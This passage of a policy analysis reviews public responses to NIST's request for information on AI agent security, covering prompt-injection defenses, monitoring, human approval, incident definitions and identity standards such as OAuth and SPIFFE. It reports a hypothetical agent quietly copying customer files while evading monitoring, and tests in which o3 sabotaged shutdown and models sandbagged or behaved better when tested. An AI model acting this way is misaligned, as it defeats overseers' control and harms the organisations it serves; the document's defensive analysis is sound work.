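When the model outputs a request to pay, the scaffolding passes it to a separate program, which checks it against fixed rules before anything reaches the bank. The account has to be on a list of approved suppliers, the amount has to be below a limit, and the agent may make only a certain number of payments an hour. The new account isn't on the list, so the program blocks the payment, even if the attacker has completely fooled the model. Li and colleagues give similar examples of such rules, including limits on how often an agent may delete files.

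AWS calls this arrangement a "security box" and wants every interaction between the agent and the outside world to pass through it. AWS says that manipulating the model cannot bypass the box, but this is true only of actions that the rules forbid. The rules would still let through a false invoice in the name of an approved supplier, and they would not have stopped the hijacked email assistant from marking a deadline warning as read. AWS expects that specialized agents may one day replace some of the fixed rules, because they could consider more context.

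A stricter design fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything from outside. In CaMeL, a research framework that Li and colleagues describe, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the emails or web pages and extracts information from them. Software tracks which values came from untrusted text and prevents them from influencing sensitive operations. Hidden text in an invoice could make the second model report a wrong amount, but it could not add a step to the plan. Dziemian and colleagues recommended a similar approach after the 2026 hijacking competition. This design is less flexible because someone has to define in advance which sequences of actions are legitimate, and nobody knows how to do that for an assistant that takes any request.

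#### Least privilege

The invoice agent needs to read one mailbox and create payments. It does not need to edit the list of approved suppliers, and if it had that access, the attacker would have it add the new account first. AWS argues that least privilege matters at least as much for agents as for ordinary software, because an agent with too much access can do more harm in less time.

Precise permissions are hard to maintain, though. A company with hundreds of agents and tools could end up with thousands of rules that nobody fully understands. Li and colleagues suggest starting with role-based access control, which NIST researchers developed in the 1990s for human staff. An administrator gives permissions to a role, such as invoice clerk, and assigns people or agents to it. Li and colleagues would add a limit on accumulated risk, so an agent could make many small payments but would have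 to stop when the total got too high. They present this as a direction for research. Respondents also made many proposals for giving each agent its own identity, because a system can't enforce rules about what an agent may do if it can't tell which agent is making a request.

#### Isolation

Agents often run code, and coding agents run code that no person has reviewed. Isolation keeps that code away from the rest of the computer. A container, the lighter method, gives a program its own files and settings, but all containers on a machine share the kernel, the central part of the operating system that controls memory and hardware. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let a malicious program escape. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so the program would also have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine.

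Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, recommended virtual machines over containers for this reason, according to Wallsten and Lam. Critics usually object that virtual machines start more slowly and use more memory. AWS says it has removed much of this delay and memory use with Firecracker, its open-source software for very small virtual machines, which it describes as having "the speed of containers". For agents that operate a desktop, Li and colleagues accept either method if the agent has few privileges.

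Even perfect isolation would not protect the company with the invoice agent, because the agent needs access to the payment system to do its job and the attacker wants it to use that access.

#### Monitoring and rollback

A monitor records an agent's actions as they happen and compares them with the agent's normal behavior. If an agent that usually pays ten familiar suppliers a day tries to pay six new ones, the monitor can alert someone or suspend the agent. Elastic, which sells search and security software, proposed a system that would isolate a suspicious agent and reverse its actions before other systems relied on them. AWS said agents must not be able to alter their own logs, just as a company wouldn't let employees edit the records an auditor relies on.

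Wallsten and Lam report that respondents considered monitoring essential but immature, partly because there are few standards for what to log. Like filters, monitors will mostly raise false alarms if hijacks are rare, and someone still has to investigate them.

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state, for example by restoring a saved copy of a database. It works for files and records that the company controls. It cannot unsend an email, and a bank might not return a payment. Li and colleagues point out that recovery can also cause problems, because a restarted task may repeat actions it has already taken. If the company restores yesterday's records and restarts the invoice agent, the agent could pay the same invoices twice.

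#### Human approval

Nearly all respondents wanted a person to approve some of an agent's actions, and they commonly recommended reserving approval for actions with serious consequences. Docusign, the electronic signature company, described an agent that renews a $1 million contract without human approval. When people must approve every action, the constant stream of requests leads them to click "yes" without reading. AWS warned that this shifts liability to people "placed in a position to fail".

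AWS proposes a way to decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. At first, a person decides on every high-consequence action, and the company using the agent records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and how it turned out. If the person and the agent agree for long enough on one kind of action, the person can review those actions afterward instead of beforehand, and eventually the agent may take them alone. The company restores approval if results get worse, and some actions always need it. This approach is sensible for common actions such as small payments, but it works less well for rare disasters, because a long record of ordinary invoices is weak evidence of how the agent will handle one written by an attacker.

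Li and colleagues suggest that users could set a level of risk above which the agent must ask first, and receive regular summaries of its other actions. The agent would then need a good estimate of the risk, and a hijacked model can't be relied on to provide one.

These controls vary widely in maturity. Li and colleagues consider lists of permitted tools and human confirmation the most mature, since many companies already use them. Filters and instruction training are in early commercial use, and neither is reliable alone. Frameworks for building agents generally lack good ways to separate privileges among agents. Li and colleagues asked NIST and CAISI for a reference design that combines the layers, for developers and auditors to use as a checklist.

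### Extending existing frameworks

According to Wallsten and Lam, respondents most often said that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks to agents instead of creating a new one. Amazon, Microsoft, the conglomerate Hitachi and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology all took this position. So did BSA (2026), a software trade association, which wants to modernize traditional defenses without replacing them.

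Amazon argues that an agent is mostly ordinary software. Its databases, login systems and connections to other programs need the usual code review and testing. The model is the exception because its output varies, so Amazon says developers have to supplement conventional tests with simulated attacks and repeat them whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

A flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects AI models to a user's files and messaging apps, supports this view. Li and colleagues describe how an attacker could run programs on the user's computer after a single click. The attack did not involve the model's behavior. NIST had reasonably set such ordinary weaknesses aside to focus its request, but ignoring them would be a bad way to secure a product.

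Extending a framework often means writing an overlay. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalog of security controls, and an overlay is a selection of those controls adapted to a particular kind of system. According to NIST, its staff first describe how an organization uses the AI system, then assess the risks, choose and adapt controls, and look for risks that no existing control covers. CAISI said the responses to its request would inform an overlay for agents.

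NIST's slides show a possible adaptation, taken from a draft for another framework. The existing text calls for an organization to manage the credentials of its authorized users, services and hardware. A possible addition for agents calls for each agent to have its own traceable credentials, and for organizations to keep passwords and similar secrets in a secure store instead of in code or prompts. The addition is useful, but nearly all of it would have been familiar to a security engineer in 2015. Cases in which an agent uses valid credentials for the wrong purpose are harder to address. If NIST finds many of these in its search for risks not yet covered, extending the existing text will involve more new work than the word "extension" suggests.

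### How much the agreement is worth

Many respondents sell what they recommend. AWS says it has implemented the building blocks of its security box in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a commercial service. CrowdStrike advised using "AI Detection and Response" and several other types of product it offers. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike targets AI security gap with Falcon platform expansion at RSAC Conference* (2026) reports that the company announced more tools for securing agents two weeks later. Taylor (2026), whose small company TrustMyBot builds certification systems for agents, asked in *Docket NIST-2025-0035* for a way to judge whether an agent is fit to do business.

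Wallsten and Lam don't think this captures the process, because the respondents sell products for many different layers and no single company could dictate the result. They worry more that if NIST favors one design, every other company will have to build to it. They are right that no single company could dictate the result, but a small developer would still face a long and expensive list if each vendor recommends its own layer and NIST accepts them all. Among the respondents they summarize, only ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned directly that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones.

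The responses are also not all independent. TechNet (2026), a technology trade association, asked for "deterministic cybersecurity controls with dynamic, reasoning-based defenses", which is nearly word for word what the Frontier Model Forum wrote. The two groups may share members or have drawn on the same document, and either would make the shared wording weaker evidence of agreement. Many companies also filed their own comments while belonging to associations that filed too, so a tally of responses would count some opinions several times.

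Wallsten and Lam's list includes no hospital, school district, consumer organization or labor union. It also doesn't include Meta or xAI, which both develop large AI models. Any of these may have filed without making the list, or let an association file for them. But the list includes many companies that build, sell or protect agents and few of the people who will be affected by agents' mistakes. CAISI's listening sessions on healthcare, finance and education could correct some of this. Of those three sectors, only finance is well represented among the listed filings.

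NIST had asked for concrete examples and case studies, and some respondents supplied evidence. The Princeton researchers shared their findings on how reliably agents perform, and MIT researchers attached the 2025 AI Agent Index, their study of existing agents. CrowdStrike gave figures from its own threat report, including an 89% rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI. But that figure measures attackers' use of AI, which NIST had excluded from its request, and doesn't show how often attackers hijack companies' agents.

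There is much less data on whether the recommended controls work. The responses from Perplexity, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum give no measurements of how much any control reduces successful attacks, and neither does AWS's summary of Amazon's response. This is a smaller problem for fixed rules, because anyone can read a rule that blocks payments to unknown accounts and verify that it does so. The gap is serious for monitoring and human approval, because their value depends on how many attacks a monitor catches among its false alarms and how often a tired reviewer notices that something is wrong.

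## Where did the respondents disagree?

Respondents who recommended much the same controls disagreed about how firmly NIST should press them, which dangers count as security problems, how reliable an agent has to be, and whether damage by an authorized agent is an "incident". Some mixed strict and relaxed positions. The think tank FDD asked for the firmest rules but thought none of the threats it described were unique to agents. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, argued in *CEI Comments on NIST's Request for Information* (2026) for regulatory sandboxes, in which developers try out products under a regulator's supervision. But it also called AI safety and AI security "inextricably linked", which most of industry would not do.

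### Voluntary guidance or minimum requirements

TechNet makes the fullest case for voluntary guidance. It wants NIST to describe the results agents should achieve and let developers choose the design. For example, the guidance might say that an agent can't use a tool without permission, and that its owner can trace and undo what it did. Nobody yet knows which defenses will work best, so a rule written around one design could keep companies using it after a better one appears. Risks also vary a lot, so an agent that drafts marketing copy shouldn't have to meet the same requirements as one that can change a company's main database.

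The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) takes the same position, and both groups cite aviation, where US regulators have replaced some uniform design rules with safety performance rules. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) offers its own standard, CTA-2114, as a model. The standard lists threats to machine learning systems and controls against them, and each organization adapts the list to its own risks. Wallsten and Lam also count BSA among the associations that want voluntary guidance.

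In *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Siskind, Shea and Chernin, 2026), FDD asks NIST to set minimum engineering requirements for which actions an agent may take, how it calls tools, how people change it, and how operators contain a failure. NIST would add these requirements to its existing publications on systems engineering and secure software development, and federal agencies would buy only agents that comply.

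They reason that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which someone allowed the agent to do something it should never have been able to do. They recommend a method from Idaho National Laboratory in which an organization identifies the outcomes it can't accept, traces every route to them, and redesigns the system to close those routes. An agency that pays benefits might decide that no agent may both change a recipient's bank account and send money to it, a rule that would hold whatever went wrong inside the model.

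Siskind and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the market will correct itself. In February 2026 the security company Koi found that 824 of about 10,700 add-ons on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent "skills", were malicious or unauthorized, or about one in 13. Anyone who installed one gave its author access to whatever the agent could reach.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. FDD's requirements would bind only federal agencies and their suppliers, and FDD says it doesn't want to slow adoption. Like FDD, TechNet and CCIA want the government to use its purchasing power to favor secure products. They still disagree about whether NIST should write requirements specific enough for a purchasing officer to reject a product that fails them.

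The associations' version has a practical weakness, because an agency can't demand a given level of resistance to prompt injection until people agree on how to measure it. TechNet itself describes evaluation as one of the most underdeveloped areas in agent security, and CCIA says evaluation methods "are in their infancy". The comparison with aviation doesn't help much either, because aviation regulators can ground an aircraft that performs badly and NIST has no similar power over AI agents.

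FDD has the better case on controls an inspector could check today, such as separate credentials for each agent or a working off switch. But a mandatory design for defenses against prompt injection would probably be out of date within a year or two, so the associations have the stronger argument there.

Some respondents wanted something in between. BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs industry self-regulation programs, pointed to its work on AI in hiring, which combines voluntary frameworks with independent review. The Computing Research Association (CRA, 2026) accepted that NIST can't mandate adoption but wanted it to turn "human-in-the-loop" into testable practices. For coding agents, NIST would define who is accountable for the code, when a person must approve the agent's changes, and how to measure whether that oversight is adequate.

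### Misaligned agents and human control

NIST's request covered models that pursue the wrong objectives without having been compromised, so respondents disagreed about how much weight to give them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, wants NIST to treat them as a central concern. It describes a "synthetic insider", an agent that has legitimate access and uses it for goals nobody gave it.

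A company's research agent might have permission to read any customer file it needs. Over six months, it could copy details from thousands of files into its own notes, a few at a time. Every step would be within its permissions, so a program that checks each request against fixed rules would allow them all. The agent also has no colleagues in the usual sense who might notice odd behavior. The institute adds that an agent able to navigate a complicated organization could also work out how the organization monitors it.

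The institute's evidence comes mostly from tests. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials, and other researchers found models that deliberately did badly on evaluations of their abilities. Such experiments show that a model can behave this way, but not how often a company's own agents will. The institute treats the findings as a "baseline, not a tail scenario", which the findings alone don't establish.

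It also cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents interacted in ways their makers hadn't planned, including writing malware and starting a "religion". CCIA, responding to news coverage rather than to the institute, says such examples overstate what agents can do, because the systems only reproduce patterns from their training data. This is a reasonable response to people who thought the agents were conscious, but a poor one to a security engineer, since malware does the same damage whether or not its author had intentions. CCIA accepts that Moltbook exposed real technical problems, such as access keys that outsiders could find.

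Siskind and colleagues give a better reply in FDD's filing. They say that whether an agent fails through an attack, a misconfiguration or "goal overreach", engineers should respond the same way, by deciding what must never happen and making it impossible. A monthly cap on how many customer files the research agent can read would limit the damage whether the agent was misaligned or hijacked. The Consumer Technology Association likewise thinks existing security and risk management practices can deal with many of the risks. CNAS says in *Agent Security RFI* that many of the underlying questions are old, though agents add some new ones.

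This reply works for containment but not for testing. Siskind and colleagues want agencies to test agents before authorizing them and after major changes. If a model can recognize a test and behave better during it, a clean result means little. The Future of Life Institute therefore wants long covert observation under realistic working conditions, as well as staged attacks. This would be slow and expensive, and is probably worth doing only for agents with a lot of access. But conventional security testing has no substitute for it, because ordinary programs don't recognize a test and behave better during it.

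The institute also wants engineers to design for human control and keep checking that it works. CCIA says that where people can't approve actions in real time, they can review them afterward and keep clear authority to stop the system. The institute objects that people can keep that authority formally after they have lost the practical ability to use it. If an agent has handled a company's payroll for three years and the clerks who understood payroll have left, managers may still be able to switch the agent off, but then employees wouldn't get paid. This problem is familiar in industrial automation, and a company could test for it by switching the agent off for a day.

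The institute is less convincing when it says monitoring systems for higher-risk agents must be able to shut the agents down without waiting for a person. Agents do act faster than people can respond, but most of a monitor's alarms are likely to be false, so a monitor with this power would often stop legitimate work. Pausing only the suspicious action would usually disrupt less work.

### How reliable an agent has to be

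Researchers at Princeton University wrote about agents that fail without an attacker or a hidden goal. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, usually giving an agent the same task five times. They measured whether the agent behaved the same way each time, coped with reworded instructions and technical faults, and could tell when it was likely to fail. They also measured how much harm its failures did.

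Between early 2024 and late 2025, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable by these measures. Larger models were sometimes less consistent, apparently because they had more ways to approach a task. The researchers give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical cases. A customer who is refused can ask again, so the airline can no longer enforce its refund policy.

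They conclude that agents working alone in critical infrastructure will probably need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% (three to five "nines"). In March 2026 they judged that no agent was close. They distinguish such work from tasks where a person reviews the output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful coding assistant but would be unacceptable managing a database unattended.

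They don't specify whether the target applies to a whole task or to each step, and the difference is very large. If a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
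| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right would fail about one 100-step job in ten. To complete 99.9% of such jobs, it would have to get about 99.999% of its steps right. To complete 99.999% of the jobs, it could fail only about one step in ten million.

Real agents often notice a mistake and try again, so they can do better than the formula predicts. They can also do worse, because an early mistake can mislead every later step. The Princeton researchers list how errors build up over long sessions as an open research question, because current evaluations mostly measure single tasks.

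One reply to the targets is that the agent doesn't have to meet them alone. If an agent fails in 1% of its steps and a separate check catches 99% of those failures, only one step in 10,000 fails unnoticed. This is the reasoning behind the layered defenses that TechNet and others recommend. It holds only if the check and the agent tend to make different mistakes. A second model with similar training may make the same mistake as the agent, and a tired human reviewer will catch fewer than 99% of failures.

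TechNet also argues that developers find many of the best safeguards by deploying agents and seeing what goes wrong. That suits agents that schedule meetings, but few people would want developers to learn this way on a power grid. TechNet accepts that requirements should rise with the stakes, but it doesn't propose a number, and neither do CCIA, the Consumer Technology Association or the app developers' group ACT.

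A very high success rate would be hard to verify. Even if an agent completes every test task, a tester needs about 3,000 tasks to be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 99.9%, and about 300,000 for 99.999%. Running each task five times can reveal inconsistency but isn't enough to establish such high reliability. The researchers also want companies to repeat the evaluation regularly, because updates to a model can make it less reliable. For critical infrastructure, limiting what an agent can do may be more practical than proving that it almost never fails.

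The Princeton figures are also a weak basis for a fixed threshold. The Princeton University group called its findings "preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks" in another submission to NIST, and developers have since released newer models. The case for a common way of measuring reliability is stronger, and it has some support inside the agency. NIST (2026) listed consistent measurement of AI performance, reliability and security among its priorities in slides from April.

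### When an authorized agent causes harm

According to Wallsten and Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both argue that existing definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm. Those definitions come from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which covers the government's computer systems, and SP 800-61, NIST's guide to responding to incidents.

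FISMA defines an incident partly as an event that endangers information or a computer system "without lawful authority". Suppose an agency tells an agent to remove duplicate records from a database, and the agent deletes 40,000 valid ones. The agency gave the agent permission to delete records, and there was no intruder or stolen password, so it isn't clear that anything happened without lawful authority.

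The second part of the definition covers violations of law or of an organization's security policies. An agency could therefore keep the old definition and write a policy that forbids agents from going beyond a task's purpose. This would cover many cases, but the agency would have to word the policy before it knew what its agents might do. Two agencies with different policies would also count the same event differently. Anthropic and Microsoft seem to be right that the definition needs revising.

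In a talk abstract that NIST (2026) published for the May workshop on AI incidents, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services called the guide's established phases of incident response proven but said each "requires rethinking" for AI systems, including agents. After an ordinary attack, responders remove the intruder's software and restore the data. After the agent deletes the valid records, there may be nothing to remove. If the agency restores the database and gives the same agent the same instruction, the agent may delete the records again.

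If a broader definition counted every harmful mistake by an agent as an incident, a meeting booked on the wrong day could qualify, and serious cases would be hard to find among thousands of trivial reports. A threshold for the severity of harm would avoid this. The October guidance at least gives responders a word, "uninstructed", for actions that nobody directed.

Respondents also disagreed about how incidents should be reported. The Future of Life Institute wants mandatory reports above a certain scale, because companies have good reasons to keep failures quiet. The Princeton researchers prefer aviation's system of anonymous, structured reports, which they credit with large gains in safety. Mandatory reports are better for counting incidents, but people may describe their own mistakes more honestly when they can't be identified. Siskind and colleagues want reports to trace how harm spread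 from one system to another, as well as list technical signs of an attack.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute says competitors may also fear that sharing information would expose them to antitrust law. A 2014 government statement says that sharing technical details of cyber threats is unlikely to break the law, but it mainly describes details such as malicious web addresses and the digital fingerprints of files. The institute wants the statement to cover prompt injection patterns and signs of poisoned data too. It also wants an antitrust safe harbor for AI companies that work together on safety and security.

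### Small developers and the choice of a design

ACT, The App Association (2026) says programs often shut out small businesses, even without a rule against them, by assuming a level of staff and money that only the largest companies have. It cites a Reuters report that high costs and a shortage of auditors for the Defense Department's supplier cybersecurity certification led some small suppliers to leave the defense industry or consider leaving.

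ACT wants NIST to scale its expectations to an agent's authority, with basic practices that most developers can manage and stricter ones for agents that can do more damage. An assessment would cover factors such as which actions the agent can take, which data and tools it can reach, and who oversees its riskier actions. This is sensible. A two-person company can build an agent with access to a bank's payment system, and the company's size shouldn't lower the requirements. ACT's principle is consistent with this, since it bases requirements on the agent's authority.

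ACT and TechNet both raised competition directly, although Wallsten and Lam call ACT the only respondent to do so. TechNet warned against "pay to play" systems in which an agent needs a costly certificate or a place in a private registry before websites will deal with it. TechNet's members include large technology companies, so the concern isn't limited to small firms.

Identity is also Wallsten and Lam's main example of how a technical choice can become a barrier to entry. Several respondents proposed their own designs for identifying agents. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed an agent naming service that relies on them. If NIST chose that design, developers would have to build for it, and many would presumably need to buy a domain name for their agents. GoDaddy's design could be the best one technically, but the company whose design NIST picked would gain a lasting advantage. Wallsten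 and Lam expect this even if the standard is voluntary, because courts, insurers and government buyers are likely to adopt it.

This is a good argument for describing results instead of a design, as the trade associations want. But that approach has a disadvantage for the companies ACT represents. When a standard sets only the result, each developer has to prove that its own method works, and a large company can afford far more testing than a small one. A small developer may be better off with specific instructions. ACT makes a similar point when it asks for practical templates and clarity about what counts as acceptable, even though Wallsten and Lam list it among the groups that want non-prescriptive guidance.

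NIST could set the required result and also publish one or more optional designs that meet it. Free testing tools, which TechNet and CCIA both recommend, would make it easier to prove that a different design works. Both cite Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework. If NIST published only one optional design, though, cautious buyers would probably treat it as the standard.

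## How could existing identity standards be applied to AI agents?

For decades, companies have controlled which people and programs may use their systems, and they already have standards for most of that work. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper by Harold Booth, Bill Fisher, Ryan Galluzzo and Joshua Roberts of NIST, proposes applying those standards to agents before anyone writes new ones. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), for which they wrote the paper, published it on February 5, 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the premise is that a company should treat each agent as an identifiable entity instead of anonymous automation running on a shared login.

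### What the concept paper proposes

The NCCoE would use commercial products to build a working example in its laboratories, then publish a practice guide with the details and lessons learned. The paper is inconsistent about how firm this plan is, since in one place the NCCoE "is planning" the project and in another it will "consider" one after reading the comments. In November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project's status as soliciting comments.

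The paper names five areas of interest:

- Identification would let access systems distinguish agents from people, and control whether an agent needs a person's approval or may act alone.
- Authorization covers how a company grants rights to an agent and enforces them.
- Access delegation links an agent to the particular user it works for, so that someone remains accountable.
- Logging and transparency links each action to the agent that took it.
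- Tracking data flows means recording where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that a system can consider the source before it allows an action.

The first four are familiar to anyone who manages logins. The fifth is newer, and none of the standards in the paper was designed for it.

Booth and colleagues also ask the public six groups of questions. The general questions are about what companies use agents for and how agents differ from other software. The other groups cover identification, authentication, authorization, auditing and prompt injection. Auditing includes non-repudiation, which means being able to prove who did something even if they deny it.

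Several questions have no ready answer in the standards. Should an agent's identity be permanent, or last only for one task? How does a company apply least privilege to an agent if nobody can fully predict what it will need to do? If an agent combines data from several sources, is its user allowed to see the result? For example, a sales manager might be allowed to see travel bookings and meeting titles separately, but a summary of both would reveal a secret merger.

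The paper suggests demonstrating three uses of agents, all inside organizations. Office agents would manage calendars, draft policy documents and recommend decisions. Security agents would analyze security data and take or recommend action, which is riskier because the data is sensitive. Software development agents would help write and deploy programs.

The project would initially leave out agents that come from untrusted outside sources. That excludes the patient's agent that rebooks a dentist appointment, because the dentist doesn't control it. Starting inside one organization is sensible, since the same administrators can manage the agent, the login service and the systems the agent uses. But many of the agents NIST described when it launched the initiative, such as those that shop for people, must use websites run by other organizations. Booth and colleagues say a later phase could cover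 them.

### What each standard does and leaves out

The paper lists six standards and protocols. One, the Model Context Protocol, relies on some of the others for login and permissions. The remaining five do different jobs, and a company would probably need several of them at once.

#### OAuth

OAuth lets a program use someone's account without knowing their password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) gives the example of a budgeting service that needs a customer's bank transactions. The customer logs in at the bank and approves the request, and the bank gives the budgeting service an access token. The token has a scope, such as permission to read transactions but not to move money, and it soon expires.

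The customer is the resource owner, the budgeting service is the client, the bank's login system is the authorization server, and the system that holds the transactions is the resource server. When an agent is used instead of the budgeting service, the agent's software is the client.

OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012. Version 2.1 combines it with later security advice and removes features that proved insecure. Version 2.1 was still a draft in September 2026, but this shouldn't delay the NCCoE much, because it is compatible with 2.0 as long as developers have followed the current security advice.

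OAuth doesn't define how the user logs in. It doesn't define any scopes either, so the company's systems determine what a permission called "submit reports" allows.

#### OpenID Connect

OpenID Connect adds login. After a person signs in, the login service issues an identity token that identifies the person to an application and can include when and how they signed in. The token doesn't determine what that person, or an agent working for them, may do next. Because identity tokens and access tokens can look very similar, Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* requires a label on access tokens that stops a system from accepting one in place of the other.

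#### SPIFFE and SPIRE

Programs need to prove their identity too, and they usually do so with a secret key stored in a file. Anyone who copies the file can pose as the program. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, avoids this by identifying a program from where and how it is running. SPIRE is software that implements the framework.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes two checks. SPIRE first verifies the machine, for example by checking with the cloud provider that an identity document from that machine is genuine. It then gets information from the machine's operating system about the program requesting an identity, and compares it with a description an administrator registered earlier. If they match, the program receives a short-lived certificate and a private key, and SPIRE replaces both automatically before they expire.

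SPIFFE leaves permissions to other systems. It also assumes that programs are well isolated, so that a malicious one can't steal another's credentials. Its identities are assigned to software rather than to individual conversations, so ten copies of an agent working for ten employees can share one. The link to a particular employee has to come from somewhere else, such as OAuth.

#### SCIM

The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) is a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. When an employee leaves, a company can use it to close all their accounts from one place. The company could do the same when it retires an agent. Without something like SCIM, old agents would leave behind working accounts that nobody remembers. SCIM doesn't authenticate users or agents, or decide what they may do.

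#### Next Generation Access Control

Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) stores a company's access rules as a graph, a network of points that represent users, files and their attributes. An administrator might connect an agent to a group called "expense agents" and give that group the right to submit reports but not to approve them. The rules can also change after an event, so submitting a report could automatically end the agent's right to edit it.

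These rules can be much more precise than an OAuth scope, but NGAC needs another system to establish who is making a request, and somebody has to write the rules. Booth and colleagues call NGAC "suitable for agentic systems" because it supports delegation and least privilege, though they cite no trial with agents.

### Zero trust and NIST's own guidelines

The NCCoE would also apply NIST's existing guidelines, including its publication on zero trust. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) describes zero trust as the idea that systems shouldn't automatically trust users or devices. Many companies used to trust anything connected to the office network. Under that approach, an agent running on a company server could reach far too much, because it would be inside the network from the start.

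Zero trust and OAuth aren't fully compatible. Hardt and colleagues explain that the authorization server applies the company's policies when it creates a token, and the receiving system can then check only that the token is valid. An agent with an eight-hour token may therefore keep its access for eight hours, even if the company would have refused it after the first hour. Short-lived tokens reduce this problem but don't remove it.

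The *Digital Identity Guidelines*, whose current edition NIST published in July 2025, mainly concern people. They cover how to verify someone's identity and how that person logs in. The part by Temoshok, Richer and colleagues (2025) covers how one organization passes the result to another. The guidelines matter for agents because delegation depends on a secure login. An attacker who can sign in as an employee can also give an agent that employee's authority.

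A third set of guidelines is *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) wrote the draft, and NIST (2026) announced the final version on September 15. The guidelines advise agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

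Many organizations haven't put the existing standards fully into practice. In its response to the January request for information, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) said that the identity systems organizations have deployed fall short of the detailed answers that agents and their users expect. PYMNTS reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August 2026 that federal agencies had no unified system for identifying agents.

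### One expense report from start to finish

Suppose an employee named Ruth asks an agent to file $511 in expenses from a work trip: $412 for a hotel, $38 for taxis and $61 for meals. The NCCoE hasn't published a design for this, but a company could combine the standards as follows.

1. Before anyone uses the agent, an administrator adds it to the company's directory and names a person responsible for it. SCIM creates a matching account in the expense system. The administrator also registers a description of the agent's program with SPIRE.
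2. The agent's program starts on a company server. SPIRE checks the server and the program, then issues a certificate for the identity *spiffe://example.com/agents/expenses*. The agent now has its own identity but no authority over Ruth's expenses.
3. Ruth makes her request, and the agent's software sends her browser to the company's login service. She signs in there with a passkey, so the agent never sees her credentials. The login service shows what the agent wants to do, which is to read her receipts folder and to create and submit expense reports. She approves this for one hour.
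4. The login service sends the browser back with a temporary code. The agent's software exchanges the code for a first access token, using its certificate to prove which program it is.
5. The agent reads the receipts. It then asks the login service for a second token that works only at the expense system, only for creating and submitting reports, and only for ten minutes. It presents both the first token and its own SPIFFE credential, to show whose authority it is using and who is acting.
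6. The agent sends the report to the expense system along with the second token.

Step 5 uses *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an extension to OAuth by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. It distinguishes delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity while acting for Ruth, from impersonation, in which the receiving system treats the agent as if it were Ruth. The company should choose delegation here, because with impersonation it could implement all these standards and still be unable to tell the agent's actions from Ruth's in the expense system.

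#### What the token contains

The second token is a short piece of data digitally signed by the login service. Most of its fields come from Bertocci's specification, and Jones and colleagues added "act". The values below are invented.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | login.example.com | The service that issued the token |
| sub | ruth@example.com | The person whose authority the agent is using |
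| act | spiffe://example.com/agents/expenses | The agent that is acting |
| client_id | expense-agent | The application that requested the token |
| aud | expenses.example.com | The only system that should accept the token |
| scope | reports.create reports.submit | The permitted actions |
| iat and exp | 14:00 and 14:10 | When the token was issued and when it expires |
| jti | 7f3a | A unique number for this token |

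The token doesn't contain Ruth's password or the amount of her expenses. The scope would allow a report for $511 or $5,110, so a spending limit has to come from somewhere else.

#### How the expense system checks it

The expense system first confirms that it has received an access token and not an identity token. It then checks that the token came from the company's login service, is intended for the expense system, has a valid signature, and hasn't expired. Bertocci requires the system to reject the token if any check fails. The expense system can do all this without contacting the login service, because it can verify the signature with a public key.

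An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend binding the token to its owner, so that the agent must also prove it has a particular private key. A thief who copied the token from a log file couldn't use it without the key.

Next, the expense system decides whether to allow this particular request. The scope covers submitting a report, so the request passes that check. The company can also add NGAC rules. For example, it could let agents submit reports of up to $1,000 but bar them from approving any report or changing the bank account that receives the money. Bertocci's specification leaves such decisions to the company.

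#### What the company logs

The login service records that Ruth signed in at 13:58 and approved the agent's request, and that it issued token 7f3a at 14:00. The expense system records that the agent, acting for Ruth, submitted report 8841 for $511 at 14:03 with token 7f3a. An auditor can match the two records by token number. The agent's software should keep a third log, with Ruth's original request and the receipts the agent read, because the other two don't show what she asked for. OAuth doesn't require this third log.

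#### How access ends

The second token expires at 14:10, and the first expires an hour after Ruth's approval. If Ruth withdraws her approval at 14:05, the agent can't get new tokens, but the second token may work for another five minutes. Jones and colleagues warn that exchanging one token for another creates no tight link between them, so canceling the first doesn't automatically cancel the second. The expense system could check the token with the login service on every request, which would remove the five-minute delay but make each request slower.

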